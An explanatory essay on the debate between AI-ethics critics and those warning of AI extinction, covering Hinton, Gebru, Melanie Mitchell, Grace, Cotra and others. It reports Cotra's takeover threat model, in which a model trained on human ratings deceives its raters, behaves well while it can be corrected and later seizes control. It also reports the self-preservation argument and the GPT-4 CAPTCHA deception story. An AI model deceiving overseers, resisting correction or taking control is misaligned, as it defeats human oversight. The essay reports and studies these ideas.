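Comparing harms like these with extinction requires an estimate of what extra effort would achieve. Suppose a law would certainly prevent 1,000 deaths, and a safety programme at the same cost would lower the probability of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the programme would prevent 8,000 deaths on average if it lowered the probability by one in a million, but only 80 if it lowered it by one in a hundred million. By this count, the programme is better in the first case and the law in the second, but nobody can measure such small changes in probability. This uncertainty is a good reason to favour reducing harms that people can already measure. The main reason to favour preventing extinction is that nobody can correct a mistake after it happens.

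### Hinton's comparison with Gebru

In May 2023 Hinton left Google and began warning the public that AI might take control from people. A CNN interviewer asked him about Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over *Stochastic Parrots* (she says she was fired, and Google says she resigned). Hinton answered that the concerns of Gebru and her colleagues "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over, according to West Hawaii Today (2023). He told PBS the same month that many other people were already talking about bias and discrimination, and that he wanted to talk about a different risk.

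Several of the replies concerned Hinton's conduct. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google also forced out, was upset that he had not spoken up for Gebru during his decade in a position of power there. She told O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women "to worry about something farther off". Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who is president of the Signal Foundation, similarly complained in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that she had never seen him at the protests she helped to organise at Google.

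Hinton later told Rolling Stone India that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and kept quiet about her case because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. People can fairly question whether that was good enough, but the answer doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

Whittaker also found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that present harms are existential. She and Hinton were using "existential" differently. A harm can be existential for one person, by threatening her life or livelihood, without threatening humanity. Hinton was right that everyone dying would be worse than discrimination, though Whittaker was right that this is little comfort to someone jailed because of a false match.

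Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, thought Gebru's warnings were more useful than Hinton's. He pointed out in West Hawaii Today that she and her co-authors had made specific recommendations in 2021, such as documenting datasets and weighing environmental costs before building a model. Hinton, by contrast, had said it was not clear that anyone could solve the problem he described. That is a good argument for acting on Gebru's recommendations but a weaker one against Hinton, since a danger can be real before anyone knows what to do about it.

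Asked whether he stood by his remark, Hinton told Rolling Stone India that he still thought the replacement of humans was the more serious threat, but that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". He and his critics disagree about which problem should take priority, but both want discrimination addressed.

### Melanie Mitchell on whether extinction is plausible

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies AI and cognitive science, has given the fullest argument that extinction from AI is implausible. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and Yann LeCun argued that AI research does not pose an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does.

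Mitchell began with a story that had helped spread the fear. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps programs out of websites, and lied to the worker about why. Mitchell found that GPT-4 had no access to the web and that a person had prompted it at each step, suggested hiring someone, and done all the typing.

More broadly, she argued that AI systems are tools that people use, with no desires or agency of their own. In her view, they also lack the knowledge of the world that people gain from having bodies and acting on things, because they learn from text. She argued too that society's many layers of institutions and technology protect it against sudden shocks. She thought the only plausible route to catastrophe was malicious people using AI, and doubted that AI would give them a uniquely powerful weapon. She did expect AI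 to magnify disinformation and bias.

Bengio answered the point about desires by telling The Hub that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, an argument known as instrumental convergence. The same reply applies to Whittaker, who said there was no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", because a system can pursue a goal without being conscious, as a chess program does when it plays to win.

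Tegmark described a gradual route to disaster that resilience against sudden shocks might not prevent. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that did not, and armies and governments would then face the same pressure, until people no longer controlled much. Mitchell replied that AI would not become capable or autonomous enough for this in the near future, and that she saw no evidence for it.

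That was a reasonable judgement given what AI could do in 2023. AI agents now use the web and work through long tasks without a person entering each step, so the facts about GPT-4 are no longer a good guide to current systems. Her argument from the resilience of institutions is less affected because it is more about societies than software.

Mitchell has continued to warn against reading too much into fluent answers. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a discussion with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, she gave the example of ChatGPT drawing an elephant in a room that was supposed to have none, then responding that there was no elephant. In a 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, she urged researchers to test AI systems as carefully as psychologists test babies and animals. Better tests would also help people who fear AI, since they need to know what a system can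 really do.

### Whether talk of extinction serves companies

Gebru has recently focused mostly on how AI companies' interests shape the debate about risk. Goodman (2026) interviewed her for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* in October 2026, after she won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms. Two days before the interview, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards. Gebru said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves so that nobody would hold them liable under existing laws. She called claims of existential risk overblown and the lobbying "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

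A month later, Gebru discussed the environmental damage done by data centres on the journalist Gil Duran's podcast. She thinks the centres are not really necessary, according to Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026). Bender agrees with her about the marketing. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that those who promise paradise from AI and those who predict doom both exaggerate its power. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

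Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team until Musk bought the company, told Rolling Stone India that the people building AI were presenting themselves as the only ones skilled enough to protect everyone from it.

A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to distrust its word, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Airlines benefit when people believe that flying is safe, and that belief is correct. The argument also applies to only some of the people who warn about extinction. Bengio, as O'Brien notes, is the only one of the three "godfathers" who did not take a job with a technology giant. Some people who dismiss the risk also have a financial interest. The investor Marc Andreessen, who stood to gain from light regulation, called believers in existential risk "non-scientific" and warned that their rules could create a cartel of approved AI companies, according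 to Fortune (2023). He wanted fewer rules for companies, which is nearly the opposite of Gebru's view that the law should hold them responsible.

Gebru also objects to the ideas behind the effort to build AGI. She and the philosopher Émile Torres connected it to movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they trace to eugenics, the attempt to "improve" the human population by controlling who has children. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said eugenics was the part that interested her most. This history may explain why some people want to build AGI, but it does not show whether AGI would be dangerous. Anyone who distrusts the builders' values does, however, have an extra reason to fear what they might build.

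### Fei-Fei Li and laws for risks nobody has seen

Li, the creator of ImageNet, is harder to classify. She has long criticised talk of doom. In 2024 she opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks from large models, arguing that it would hurt universities and open-source developers, and in early 2025 she called for AI policy based on science rather than science fiction.

But after the governor vetoed that bill, Li joined Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, in leading a group that advised the state. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group advised lawmakers to consider dangers that nobody has yet observed. They wrote that people did not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They were uncertain whether the most extreme fears about AI were correct, but thought inaction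 would be very harmful if those fears were. This is compatible with Li's dislike of extreme rhetoric, because a person can doubt a prediction and still want to prepare for it.

### Women who take extinction seriously

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, has examined the argument that AI will cause human extinction as critically as many sceptics have. In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), she reduced it to three steps: very capable AI systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad for people by default, and the systems will be powerful enough to achieve them. She then looked for gaps in each step. She suggested, for example, that a system might be very useful with only weak goals, and that if AI can learn what a human face looks like without leaving off the nose, it might learn human values well enough too.

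Grace still thinks the danger is serious enough to justify slowing down. She disagrees with the many people who say that a country that slows down will lose a race. She argues that AI differs from an ordinary arms race, in which each side is safer with more weapons whatever the other does. If a dangerous system could kill the people who built it, building it first is not winning, and a country may do better to stop even if its rival continues.

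Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described in 2022 how training could produce a dangerous system. She imagined a company that trains a very capable model by having people rate its work. The raters reward what looks good to them, so the model can sometimes get a better rating by deceiving them than by being honest. Training would then favour a model that understands its situation and does whatever scores well. It would behave well while people could correct it, but once it was running much of the economy, it might do better by taking control. In *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*, Cotra calls a takeover likely only if companies don't find effective countermeasures.

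Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR, a non-profit organisation that tests whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own. She was one of the researchers behind *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then found the length of task at which each AI model succeeds half the time. This length, H, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continues from a starting value H₀, then after t months:

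H = H₀ × 2^(t/7)

If the length of tasks that AI models can manage doubles every seven months, a model that manages one-hour tasks would be followed 28 months later by one that manages 16-hour tasks. This is directly relevant to Melanie Mitchell's doubt that AI would become autonomous enough to be dangerous. It isn't evidence about whether such systems would turn against people, and a system that succeeds only half the time is far too unreliable for many jobs.

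Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when she left after voting to remove Altman as its head. She told a US Senate subcommittee in 2024 that many people inside the leading companies believe AGI could, at worst, cause human extinction. Her testimony is useful evidence that the warnings are not only marketing, since she was describing what insiders believe and had just fallen out with one of the companies, though insiders can be sincere and still be wrong. In a 2025 essay, Toner pointed out that even sceptics had begun to talk of human-level AI in ten or twenty years, which she thought left governments little time.

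Women also signed the May 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", including Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, computer scientists at Berkeley. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatures and named three signatories, all men. A year later, Song and Dragan joined Bengio, Hinton and 21 others in writing *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024). They argued that companies were racing to build systems that act autonomously while research on controlling them lagged behind, and that this could lead to an irreversible loss of control. They wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

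### Ethics, safety and gender

People often describe the dispute as one between "AI ethics", which studies harms such as discrimination, and "AI safety", which studies how to keep control of powerful systems. Some add that the first field consists of women and the second of men. Whittaker told Fast Company that the people who raised the earliest and most concrete concerns were generally women, particularly women of colour, and that the public listened only when it heard "from the father". Chowdhury's explanation in Rolling Stone India was that the people who fear extinction are mostly wealthy, white or male, so they "don't often suffer structural inequality" and are free to worry about hypothetical machines.

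Some evidence suggests that women researchers judge AI risk differently. Four women wrote the reply to the pause letter, and in the UCL survey, women researchers were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry. Whether women raised concerns first depends on the concern. On loss of control, Tegmark pointed out to The Hub that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would probably take control.

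Chowdhury's explanation fits the surveys less well. It implies that women and minorities would worry less about catastrophe, but in the 2022 survey of language researchers, both groups were more likely than respondents as a whole to consider a catastrophe plausible. The question covered more than loss of control, so this result does not refute her explanation.

The best-known people do not divide by gender either.

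| Position | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is implausible or a distraction | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Melanie Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker | Yann LeCun, Aidan Gomez, Gary Marcus, Marc Andreessen |
| Extinction deserves serious attention | Katja Grace, Ajeya Cotra, Beth Barnes, Dawn Song | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Paul Christiano |

Gomez helped to invent the transformer, the design behind most language models, and runs the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton has invested. He told O'Brien that fears of extinction were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Marcus and Christiano took opposite sides in September 2026, after a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly of human extinction. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Christiano, a leading safety researcher,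 saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that such fantasies made it harder to deal with the harm AI was already doing, a view close to Gebru's.

Researchers also cross between fields. In 2025 Margaret Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni and two colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as they give a system more control. Researchers in AI safety have made the same argument for years. Bengio voiced concern about biased datasets long before he spoke of extinction.

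Even if women make up a larger share of researchers in AI ethics than in AI safety, the reason could be that AI ethics draws on sociology, law and linguistics, which have more women than computer science does, rather than that women judge AI risk differently.

### Why a few famous people are a poor sample

The table shows that women and men hold both positions. Each box has four names because four fitted neatly, so the table cannot show which position is more common among women.

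Even a random sample of ten women would be too small to show what women researchers in general think about AI risk. If five of the ten thought extinction deserved more attention, the true share among all women researchers could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. Famous women are a worse guide than a random ten, because journalists look for people with strong views. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 women researchers have moderate views and 100 have strong ones, and that reporters quote 1 per cent of the moderates and 20 per cent of the others. Then 20 of the 29 women quoted, or about 69 per cent, would have strong views, although only 10 per cent of women researchers do.

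Researchers without a fixed opinion are the least likely to appear in the debate, because people with doubts rarely become spokespeople. Catherine Olsson, who worked on Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on Twitter after Hinton's warning in 2023 that she often thought about when she would quit the company "or leave AI entirely", according to the Star Tribune's *Worried AI scientists must sound alarms before it's too late*.

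The prominent women's opinions are not independent, so their agreement counts for less as evidence. Gebru, Bender and Margaret Mitchell developed and published their arguments together. Barnes built her evaluation team inside an organisation Christiano had founded, and she, Grace and Cotra belong to a fairly small community in and around Berkeley.
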